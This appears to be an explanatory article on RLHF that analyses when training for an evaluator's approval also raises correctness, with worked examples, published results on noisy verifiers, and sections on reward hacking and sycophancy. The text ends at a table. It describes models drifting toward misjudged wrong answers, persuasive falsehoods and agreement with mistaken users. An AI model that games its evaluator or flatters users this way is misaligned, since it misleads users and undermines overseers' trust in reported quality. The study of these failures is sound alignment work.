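# When optimizing for an evaluator's approval also optimizes for correctness

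## Approval, correctness and what it means to optimize both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. An evaluator picks out the good answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a pleasant tone. Developers also use it on questions that have a right answer, hoping that learning to win an evaluator's approval will teach the system to be correct.

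Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass a test. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists. Many tasks fall between these cases. A medical explanation, a legal summary or a proof written in prose is right or wrong in ways that matter, but often the only way to check it is to ask for someone's opinion.

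### From comparisons to a trained policy

The system being trained has a policy π(y|x), the probability that it gives answer y to question x. Training starts from a policy π₀, usually a language model that has already learned from examples to follow instructions. Evaluators, who may be people or other models, see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They can also rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the ratings as supplementary data.

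Training calls for far more judgments than evaluators can supply, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r(x,y) and stands in for the evaluators. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives the usual link between scores and choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that one answer has strength p and the other strength q, and that the evaluator prefers the first with probability p/(p + q). Writing the strengths as p = e^r and q = e^s turns this into

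P(first preferred) = σ(r − s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. To fit the model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.05 if the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

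Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". But if evaluators see everything and do choose by this formula, their choice probabilities determine the underlying scores up to an added constant, an earlier result that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates. With enough data, any remaining error then comes from the evaluator rather than the fitting.

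In the last step, training adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

(average of r(x,y) under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the policy π matches π₀ and grows as π favours answers that π₀ seldom gave. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the model close to its training distribution, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that it helps preserve abilities from earlier training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still gives the objective in this form.

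If a policy can set every probability freely, the optimal π(y|x) is exactly proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). This weights each answer's original probability by a factor that rises with its score. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring answer approaches 1. Developers can apply similar pressure without training by using best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from π₀ and returns the one with the highest score.

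### Two quantities and three claims

Approval, a(x,y), is the probability or score with which the evaluator accepts answer y to question x. Correctness, c(x,y), is 1 if the answer is true or does what the question asked, and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the evaluator thinks. A(π) and C(π) are their averages over questions and the policy's answers. Training raises A, but the user wants a high C. Suppose from here on that the reward model reproduces a(x,y) perfectly, so that its errors aren't confused with the evaluator's.

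"Optimizing approval also optimizes correctness" can mean several things. The endpoint claim is that any policy with the highest possible approval also has the highest possible correctness. The every-step claim is that correctness never falls while approval rises. The bounded-loss claim, which is weaker than the endpoint claim, is that the most approved policy is less correct than the most correct policy by at most a known amount.

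The endpoint claim holds exactly when, **on every question where the system can produce a correct answer, all the most approved answers are correct.** A policy can treat each question separately, so to reach the highest average approval it must put all its probability on the answers with the highest a(x,y) for each question. When the criterion holds, every such policy is as correct as it can be, since no policy can be correct on the remaining questions. If a top-approved answer is wrong on a question where a correct one was available, some policy with maximal approval gives the wrong answer and is less correct than it could be.

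The criterion requires an evaluator to rank the best answer first and has few other requirements. The evaluator can rank the second-best answer last, or approve of almost every answer, and still pass. Rescaling its approval doesn't change the outcome as long as the answers stay in the same order. The evaluator's average accuracy has little effect on whether it passes.

The endpoint claim also concerns only where the pressure leads, not whether training gets there. Razin and colleagues proved that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, because the model may give nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce.

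### One misjudged answer in a hundred

Suppose a question has 100 candidate answers, all equally likely under π₀. Forty are correct, and the evaluator gives each an approval of 0.9. Of the sixty incorrect answers, fifty-nine get 0.1 and one gets 0.97, the highest of any answer.

This evaluator is excellent by ordinary measures. If approval above one half counts as a verdict of "correct", it judges 99 of 100 answers correctly. It ranks the correct answer higher in 2,360 of the 2,400 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, or 98.3%. The correlation between approval and correctness is 0.98. Yet the policy with the highest approval always gives the answer that the evaluator misjudges, so its correctness is zero.

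Best-of-N sampling shows how correctness can fall as optimization for approval increases. It selects the misjudged answer whenever that answer appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. It selects a correct answer with probability 0.99^N − 0.59^N.

| Answers drawn (N) | Average approval | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 61% |
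| 100 | 0.94 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.97 | 5% |

Approval keeps rising as N grows, but correctness peaks at N = 8. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with real models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The paper attributes this drop to errors at the tail of the distribution of answers, which a larger search is more likely to find.

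Stopping at the right N would avoid most of the damage. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when the reward model rarely misranks a typical pair of answers, though they confirm that a large N still does harm. The right N is hard to choose because the approval column doesn't show that 8 is the place to stop. To find it, a developer has to measure correctness on at least some questions, which is the measurement the evaluator was meant to supply.

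The KL penalty works in much the same way. The penalized optimum here is 95% correct at β = 0.1, 55% correct at β = 0.02 and 4% correct at β = 0.01. A moderate penalty works because the forty correct answers together start out far more likely than the single bad one. Suppose instead that only one answer in the hundred is correct, with approval 0.9, against the same misjudged answer at 0.97 and ninety-eight rejects. Both answers now start at 1%, so the penalty favors neither. The misjudged answer remains more likely at every value of β, and correctness never reaches one half. The protection is therefore weakest on hard questions, where correct answers start out rare.

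### Why a good endpoint does not make every step safe

Correctness can fall during training even when the endpoint criterion holds. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The best is correct, has an approval of 0.9 and starts with a probability of 1%. The second is wrong, has an approval of 0.6 and starts at 49%. The third is correct but badly worded, has an approval of 0.2 and starts at 50%. The starting policy is therefore correct 51% of the time. Relaxing the penalty to β = 0.2 lowers correctness to 19%, because probability first moves from the badly worded correct answer to the wrong one. Correctness then rises to 30% at β = 0.1 and 89% at β = 0.05, and reaches 100% in the limit. A developer who checked only early in training would wrongly conclude that the evaluator was useless.

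*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. If the system may adopt any policy, including those that choose randomly among answers, the only unhackable substitutes are constant rewards, which provide no training signal, and rewards that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same is true if the system is limited to policies that score close to the best on the substitute reward.

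When policies give single answers to questions, approval and correctness rank all policies the same way exactly when a(x,y) = k · c(x,y) + b(x), with the same positive k for every question. All correct answers to a question must then get one level of approval and all incorrect answers a lower one, and the gap must be the same for every question. This standard is demanding for an evaluator and stricter than most purposes need, since a reward is hackable if some harmful step exists, even though that step may never occur in training. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their definition.

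### When the loss has a limit

The bounded-loss claim follows easily if the evaluator is nearly right about every answer. If approval differs from correctness by at most ε on every answer, the most approved policy is at most 2ε less correct than the most correct one, because the evaluator can underrate the most correct policy and overrate the most approved one by at most ε each. This bound is mainly useful when correctness comes in degrees. When correctness is either 0 or 1, any ε below one half already satisfies the endpoint criterion, because every correct answer scores above one half and every incorrect answer scores below it.

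Developers can estimate the average error on answers from π₀, but this is a much weaker guarantee than a bound on the error for every answer a system might give, which nobody can measure. Let m be the mean squared error of the scores under π₀, and let K be the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) under π, the policy one hopes to match. K measures how far π concentrates on answers that were rare under π₀. Huang and colleagues proved that, for K of at least 16, no way of selecting answers can guarantee a loss below ¼ · √(K · m) in the worst case. Among the hundred answers, a policy that always gives one particular answer has K = 100, and m is about 0.019. The lower bound on the worst-case loss is then about 0.35, even though the evaluator's verdicts are 99% accurate.

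Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation between the substitute and true rewards under the starting policy to prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. The bound rises with the gain in the substitute reward and falls as the policy moves away from the starting policy. They measure this distance by the χ² divergence (equal to K − 1 for single answers), which penalizes a shift towards very rare answers much more heavily than KL does. In the example, their theorem implies that the fully optimized policy can lose at most 0.824 standard deviations of correctness. The actual loss is 0.816, so the bound is nearly tight in this case.

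Experiments also tested the idea. For language models, a large reward model stood in for the truth, and the policy was trained against a smaller one. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the "true" reward. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These gains are small compared with the collapse, and the standard of truth was itself a model of human preference. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that staying close to the starting policy prevents a collapse than that approval brings correctness.

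### What could put a correct answer on top

Limiting movement leaves the evaluator's errors unchanged. Without such a limit, the endpoint claim requires an assumption about the errors themselves, which can be one of three kinds. Assumptions about accuracy concern how often the evaluator approves correct and incorrect answers, and they suffice if its mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. Assumptions about observation require that the evaluator sees whatever separates a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Assumptions about persuasiveness limit how much approval an answer can gain from fluency, length or confidence, so that no incorrect answer can gain more from its presentation than a correct one gains from being correct.

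## Evaluators whose errors depend only on whether the answer is correct

The easiest evaluator to analyse makes mistakes at two fixed rates. It approves every correct answer with the same probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and every incorrect answer with the same probability, the false positive rate (FPR). An answer's length, its tone and the particular mistake in it make no difference. Each judgment is also independent, so an incorrect answer that is approved once may be rejected the next time.

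If a policy answers correctly with probability C, its average approval is

A = TPR · C + FPR · (1 − C) = FPR + D · C, where D = TPR − FPR.

D is the discrimination index, also called Youden's index. Approval is a linear function of correctness with slope D. If D is positive, any change that raises approval also raises correctness, so the endpoint claim and the every-step claim both hold. If D is zero, all policies get the same approval, so approval provides no training signal. If D is negative, the policy with the highest approval is the least correct.

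D does not have to be large. If an evaluator approves 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, D is 0.1, yet the policy with the highest approval rate always answers correctly. The 99%-accurate evaluator in the earlier example failed because its single error always fell on the same answer, which an optimizer could find and repeat. When errors occur at a fixed rate, every wrong answer is equally likely to be approved, so there is no such answer to find.

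Accuracy can rank evaluators in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of a system's answers to hard questions are wrong. An evaluator that rejects everything is 95% accurate but has a D of zero. One with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 is only about 80% accurate on the same answers, but its D is 0.7, so training on its approval can improve the system.

### The same condition for comparisons

Suppose that an evaluator who compares a correct answer with an incorrect one prefers the correct one with probability q. The Bradley-Terry fit picks the gap in scores, Δ, that makes σ(Δ) equal to q, which gives

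Δ = log(q/(1 − q)).

At q = 0.7, the reward model scores the correct answer about 0.85 higher than the incorrect one. At q = 0.5 it scores them equally, and below that it scores the incorrect answer higher. If the evaluator judges each answer separately, picks the one it approves, and tosses a coin when the verdicts agree, then q = (1 + D)/2, which exceeds one half exactly when D exceeds zero.

Under the KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(Δ/β). If a policy starts out correct 10% of the time and the evaluator has q = 0.7, training raises the policy's accuracy to 21% at β = 1 and to 99.8% at β = 0.1, even though the evaluator is wrong in three comparisons out of ten. An evaluator with q = 0.9 would produce the same 99.8% policy at β = 0.26.

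### The condition applies to each question separately

A policy can choose its answer to each question separately, so D has to be positive on every question, not just on average. Suppose D is 0.6 on 90% of questions and −0.4 on the other 10%, perhaps because the evaluator believes a common myth about those. The average is 0.5, but the policy with the highest approval answers every question in that 10% incorrectly and the rest correctly.

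A system that began at 50% accuracy everywhere has improved to 90%, but one that began at 95% everywhere has got worse. The second system's approval has still risen by 6.5 percentage points, and more than half of that gain came from switching to wrong answers on the 10%.

D measured on a pooled sample of questions can be large even when D is zero on every question. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the system gets 90% of them right. The evaluator approves 90% of the answers to these questions, regardless of whether they are correct. The other half are hard, the system gets 10% right, and the evaluator approves 10% of the answers, again regardless of correctness. D is then zero on each question, but across the pool the evaluator approves 82% of correct answers and 18% of incorrect ones, for an apparent D of 0.64. This difference comes entirely from the evaluator approving more answers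 to easy questions than to hard ones, so optimizing a policy for approval does not favor one answer to a question over another.

The false positive rate can vary between questions without harm, as long as the system must answer. Variation in D is a little more troublesome. If D is positive on every question, correct answers still maximize approval, but training may lower correctness by five percentage points on questions where D is 0.1 while raising it by two points on equally many questions where D is 0.6. Approval then rises even though overall correctness falls.

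### When the system may decline to answer

Many users would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But "I don't know" is neither correct nor incorrect, so the evaluator approves it at a separate rate, and D alone no longer determines what the system learns.

Suppose an evaluator has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5, and approves abstentions 60% of the time. If a system's answer has probability p of being right, the evaluator approves it with probability 0.5 + 0.4p, so answering earns more approval than abstaining whenever p exceeds 0.25. **The system therefore learns to guess even when it is almost 75% likely to be wrong**, although D is well above zero, at 0.4, on every question.

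A guess is more likely to be approved than an abstention when p is above (s − FPR)/D, where s is the approval rate for abstaining. A developer who wants answers only when the system is at least 75% sure would need evaluators to approve abstentions 80% of the time. If evaluators approve abstentions less than half the time, the system should never abstain. The false positive rate on each question also matters. Where the evaluator knows little and approves 70% of wrong answers, guessing is better than abstaining at any level of confidence.

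### What errors do to the speed of training

When D is small, a developer needs many judgments to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Separating the two by two standard errors takes about 180 judgments of each when the TPR is 0.7 and the FPR is 0.6, but only one or two of each when the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the evaluator is usually a program such as a set of tests for code. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. On average a correct answer then scores D/σ(p) higher than an incorrect one, where p is the share of wrong answers and σ(p) is the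 standard deviation of the evaluator's verdicts. In the simplest version, with one type of correct answer and one type of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (D/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except D and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of D fixes the direction. With D above zero, p falls towards 0. At zero it stays where it is, apart from random drift, and below zero it climbs towards 1. The size of D affects only how fast this happens. The result needs some correct answers at the start: if p is exactly 1, the equation keeps it there.

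Rad and colleagues estimate that training at D = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect evaluator. With 25% errors of both kinds, their equation gives exactly that ratio when half the answers are wrong. Once only 1% are wrong, training is almost nine times slower than with a perfect evaluator, because nearly all the rejections are mistakes. The share of wrong answers shrinks as 1/t² if the evaluator never rejects a correct answer, and as 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the total training time by about three in the first case and by ten in the second.

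With a KL penalty, however, training ends with a share of wrong answers between the policy's starting share and zero. The smaller D is, the closer the final share is to the starting one. Noise therefore affects the final share unless the developer relaxes the penalty to compensate, as in the comparison example above.

To test the equation, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They computed the verdict of a full test suite and then flipped it at random, at chosen rates. The model initially solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. These are the averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps:

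| D | False positive rate | Share of correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |

The results clearly show the change of direction at D = 0. The collapse at D = −0.1 may be partly an artefact, since answers that ran past the length limit got no reward whether or not they were correct, which lowers the effective D further. The paper leaves open the claim about where training ends up, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

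The two rows with D = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points. The paper takes this as a sign that false positives do more damage, but the equation suggests that the difference mainly reflects how weak the model was. For a question on which 12.8% of answers are right, the division by σ(p) makes learning about 2.3 times faster when all the errors are false negatives than when they are all false positives, because approvals are then rare and each one gets a large weight. Near the end of training, learning is faster with false positives.

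### Reversing verdicts on purpose

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment with a stronger model, Qwen3 8B, on the Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), which come with three tests each. The reward is the share of tests an answer passes. In their main series they reversed, with some probability, every test result for the whole group of answers to a question, and drew again the next time the question came up. The model started at 0.487 on 90 held-out problems. Its scores near the end of training, averaged over two fixed checkpoints, were:

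| Chance of reversal | D | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

With up to 20% of rewards reversed, the loss is under one point, though the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. These runs came much closer to the clean result than Rad and colleagues' did, as one would expect if noise mostly slows training and the stronger model needed less time. Noise also made little difference in a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per condition. The score rose from 0.540 to a best of 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% reversed.

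In a separate series, Plesner and colleagues set the two error rates independently. With both at 50%, D is zero and the verdicts carry no information about correctness, yet the score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.781. This seems to contradict the theory, but the likely explanation is a second reward that they never corrupted. An answer without a properly marked block of code lost 0.25 points regardless of the noise, and early in training many answers ran out of space before producing any code. The model could therefore learn to finish its answers, which would raise the test score because it includes the same penalty. The 0.781 is also the highest score from many checkpoints. In the main series, the 50% runs peaked at 0.599 on average and then fell below their starting score, with wide variation between runs.

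The pattern of errors may have mattered as well as their rate. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the model's final score was 0.883 when all answers in a group were reversed together, but 0.863 when each answer's verdict was reversed independently. Shared reversals invert the ranking in a few groups and leave the rest intact, while independent errors partly scramble it in many groups. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the difference is suggestive at best.

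When a language model that guessed whether each test would pass replaced the tests, the results depended heavily on the model. The true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct answers. Real judges can favour particular wrong answers, and then two overall error rates no longer describe them.

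### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows both rates, the equation for approval can be turned around. Replace each verdict r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, with

(r − FPR)/D.

With an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8, the reward becomes 1.29 for an approval and −0.14 for a rejection. A correct answer then receives 1 on average and an incorrect one 0, as they would from a perfect evaluator. The same formula converts a policy's approval rate into an estimate of its correctness.

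The idea comes from the theory of learning from noisy labels. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues studied classifiers trained on labels randomly flipped at a fixed rate for each class. They showed that if the rates are known, the loss function can be rewritten so that noisy labels give the same loss, on average, as clean ones. The two rates must add up to less than 1, which is the condition D > 0. Unlike a classifier, which learns from a fixed set of examples, a policy in training produces its own and can drift towards whatever the evaluator wrongly approves.

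Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied the correction to language models. They also proposed a version that requires knowing only the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects. If that share is 0.2, an approved answer gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and −D for incorrect ones. This version avoids dividing by D, which magnifies random fluctuations when D is small.

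Both corrections keep approved answers above rejected ones, so neither changes which policy is best, and a correction based on pooled rates cannot fix the questions on which D is negative. A correction can change the size of the steps and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. GRPO's standardization removes any constant shift or rescaling, so the first correction would have no effect if applied before it. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it afterwards.

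In one experiment, the chance of rejecting a correct answer was set to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false positive rate of 20% throughout. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six sets of mathematics problems. Training without correction lowered the average to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

The simple theory does not easily explain the drop to 17.6%, because D was 0.75 for one group of formats and 0.35 for the other. The drop may have happened because a fixed function of the answer's text decided each error, so a wrong answer that passed once would pass every time. The paper did not isolate this cause, and its proofs do not cover such errors.

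They also tried the second correction on a real checker, a program that compares final answers and often rejects correct ones written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejections to estimate how many were mistaken. For the same 1.5B model, the correction raised the average from 31.6% with the plain checker to 33.7%. Using a language model as the only judge gave 27.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a language model as the only judge gave 8.7%, lower than the 12.6% the model scored before any training.

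### Errors that come back every time

Real test suites repeat the same errors across attempts. If three tests all miss a bug, a program with that bug passes whenever it appears. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such errors affect training, after preregistering the main hypotheses and the analysis. The experiment compared training runs on the same 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or an expanded suite of about a hundred per problem. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each suite.

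On held-out problems, the models trained on the larger suite were ahead by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. That interval is well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the limit for a harmless difference, so on average the weak tests did no meaningful damage.

The error rate varied widely between problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the model and noted which problems had answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those problems, 45.9% of the answers rewarded during training were false positives by the same measure, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the tests for only 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives. Not all of these were real bugs, because the larger test suite has faults of its own. A detailed audit confirmed that about 48% of these answers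 were wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%.

The endpoint criterion explains why the policy did not move quickly towards these errors. A wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the criterion fails, but the reward does not favour the wrong program. The share of false positives stayed roughly flat through training, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing answer, all the passing answers were wrong, so only wrong programs were rewarded.

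It is still unclear whether this eventually harms the model on similar problems. On held-out problems with weak tests, the main model scored 1.6 points lower after training on the original suite, but a second model scored 1.4 points higher. False positives did not grow in 800-step runs with two of the models. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, though, so the runs are weak evidence about a stronger system that can search for the pattern in an evaluator's mistakes.

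### When more evaluators help

Suppose evaluators each prefer the correct answer with probability 0.7 and err independently. A majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each evaluator makes new random errors each time it judges, using a majority vote mostly saves time, because training on one evaluator's verdicts would eventually average those errors out.

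Extra evaluators matter more when each has fixed blind spots that differ from person to person. If 30% of evaluators believe a myth, a believer asked a hundred times gives the same wrong verdict every time, but the majority of eleven evaluators chosen at random is right 92% of the time. The panel can change D on that question from negative to positive.

A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the evaluators share. Suppose each evaluator is right with probability 0.7 on 90% of questions and 0.3 on the other 10%. A majority vote of eleven evaluators is right 84% of the time overall, compared with 66% for one evaluator, but on the harder 10% its accuracy is only 8%, compared with 30%. As the panel grows, its overall accuracy approaches 90% and its accuracy on the harder questions approaches zero. Voting strengthens the evaluators' shared tendency, so the sign of D stays the same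 and training reaches the wrong answer sooner.

Even modest overlap in evaluators' errors limits what a panel can add. If the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ, the average of n evaluators is as noisy as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred evaluators are only as good as about five independent ones. The same applies to automatic checks. Zhang's larger suite caught bugs because it included inputs that the original three tests had missed. A hundred copies of those tests would have approved the same programs as the original three.

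## Evaluators whose errors depend on how persuasive the answer is

People judge an answer partly by how it reads. A fluent explanation, a confident tone, precise-looking figures or agreement with the reader's view can raise approval without making the answer more correct. The system can control these features, unlike the evaluator's random errors, and training for approval favors whichever features raise it.

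### How much persuasive advantage an evaluator can tolerate

Let u(x,y) be the persuasiveness of an answer, and suppose that approval depends on it in a straight line:

a(x,y) = a₀ + D · c(x,y) + w · u(x,y).

The weight w measures how strongly the evaluator responds to persuasiveness. D is now the discrimination index among equally persuasive answers, which is the extra approval a correct answer gets over an incorrect one. Approval here is a score, so it can exceed 1.

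Among the correct answers to a given question, the most persuasive one gets the most approval, and the same is true among the wrong answers. Let u₁ be the persuasiveness of the most persuasive correct answer and u₀ that of the most persuasive wrong one. The correct answer scores a₀ + D + w · u₁ and the wrong one a₀ + w · u₀, so **the correct answer scores higher only if D is greater than w · (u₀ − u₁)**. This means the wrong answer's advantage in persuasiveness, u₀ − u₁, must be less than D/w. With D = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the limit is 0.8, so the optimized policy is always correct on that question at an advantage of 0.7 and always wrong at 0.9.

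An evaluator can therefore improve by knowing more, which raises D, or by giving less weight to presentation, which lowers w. Halving w to 0.25 doubles the limit from 0.8 to 1.6. The size of the advantage depends on the system. An evaluator with a limit of 0.8 may be safe with a system whose best wrong answers have an advantage of 0.5, but unsafe with a stronger writer whose best wrong answers reach 0.9.

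A correct answer may be easier to argue for than a wrong one, because it can cite real evidence, survives checking and doesn't have to explain away the facts. If the most persuasive correct answer is more persuasive than any wrong one, the wrong answer's advantage is negative and the condition holds even at D = 0. An evaluator that can't tell right from wrong would then still reward correct answers. An opponent who can answer back, as in a debate, may also shrink a wrong answer's advantage.

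This help must extend to the most persuasive answers, though. Suppose that a question has ten correct and ten wrong answers, and that the policy is equally likely to give any of them at first. The correct answers each have a persuasiveness of 0.6. Nine of the wrong ones have 0.2, and the tenth has 1.5, so wrong answers are less persuasive on average, at 0.33. With D = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the correlation between approval and correctness is 0.89. But the tenth wrong answer is more persuasive than the correct ones by 0.9, so it scores 0.05 higher than any of them, and the policy with the highest approval always gives it.

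Persuasiveness also changes what a developer measures. The difference between the approval rates of correct and wrong answers is now D plus w times the difference in their average persuasiveness. If the wrong answers in a sample are 0.3 more persuasive on average, the measured difference for an evaluator with D = 0.4 and w = 0.5 is only 0.25. This difference depends on which answers the policy produces, and training changes those answers.

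### What has to hold at every stage of training

As before, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is

π_b(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(b·a(x,y)) / Z,

where b = 1/β, so that b = 0 gives the starting policy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small increase in b changes the probability of an answer at the rate π_b · (a − A), where A is the average approval under π_b. Answers with above-average approval gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying by c and adding up over the answers gives the rate of change of correctness:

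dC/db = average of c · a − C · A = Cov(c, a), taken under π_b.

The same calculation for approval gives dA/db = Var(a), which is never negative, so approval never falls, but correctness rises only when the covariance is positive. When correctness is 0 or 1, the covariance equals C(1 − C) times the difference in average approval between correct and wrong answers under the current policy. This difference is the discrimination index, recomputed on the answers the policy now gives. It must stay positive throughout optimization for every step to improve correctness. With many questions, the average of the within-question covariances must be positive.

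Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved related results that use only the starting policy. The total change in any behavior between b = 0 and a given b equals the behavior's covariance with e^(b·a) under π₀, divided by Z. For small b, the sign of the change depends on the behavior's covariance with approval. A developer can estimate that covariance before training, but it predicts only the first steps. They also proved that best-of-N changes a behavior by N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of answers from π₀ that score no higher than the given one. When N is large, this gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring answers.

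They apply this to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Agreement is a convenient form of persuasiveness to study because researchers can add it or leave it out. Their experiment used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

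The responses in the first test came from explicit instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write unprompted. A second test used ordinary responses. As N grew, best-of-N chose more sycophantic responses on prompts where the measured gap favored agreement, and less sycophantic ones on the other prompts. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of the effect. The size of the effect also depends on the starting policy, because optimization has very little sycophancy to amplify when the model almost never agrees with a false claim.

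How often evaluators prefer agreement is not enough to predict whether optimization will increase or reduce it. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score of +0.41 relative to the correction, and a 2% win rate to −3.89, so agreeing answers score slightly lower than corrections on average. Weak optimization would therefore reduce agreement. Strong optimization would increase it, because the typical agreeing answer still scores higher than a correction.

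If a developer can detect the persuasive feature, an obvious remedy is to penalize it. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. They proved that, among policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty only keeps agreement at its starting level. It also needs a reliable detector, and they warn that a system trained against a noisy one may learn to exploit its errors.

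### A rare answer that takes over late

A covariance that starts positive can turn negative when a rare answer has the highest reward. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), Gans gives an example with three possible answers, whose starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities, a graded form of correctness, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their misleading scores, which stand in for persuasiveness, are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times the misleading score, which gives 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

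The rare third answer's reward is 0.02 higher than the best answer's. Its acceptability is 0.5 lower, which lowers its reward by 0.30, but its misleading score is 0.8 higher, which raises its reward by 0.32. This hardly matters at the start, when the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88 and training moves probability from the second answer to the first. The figures below follow from the formula for π_b.

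| b | Average reward | Share of best answer | Share of rare answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 77% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.619 | 92% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 77% | 23% | 0.78 |
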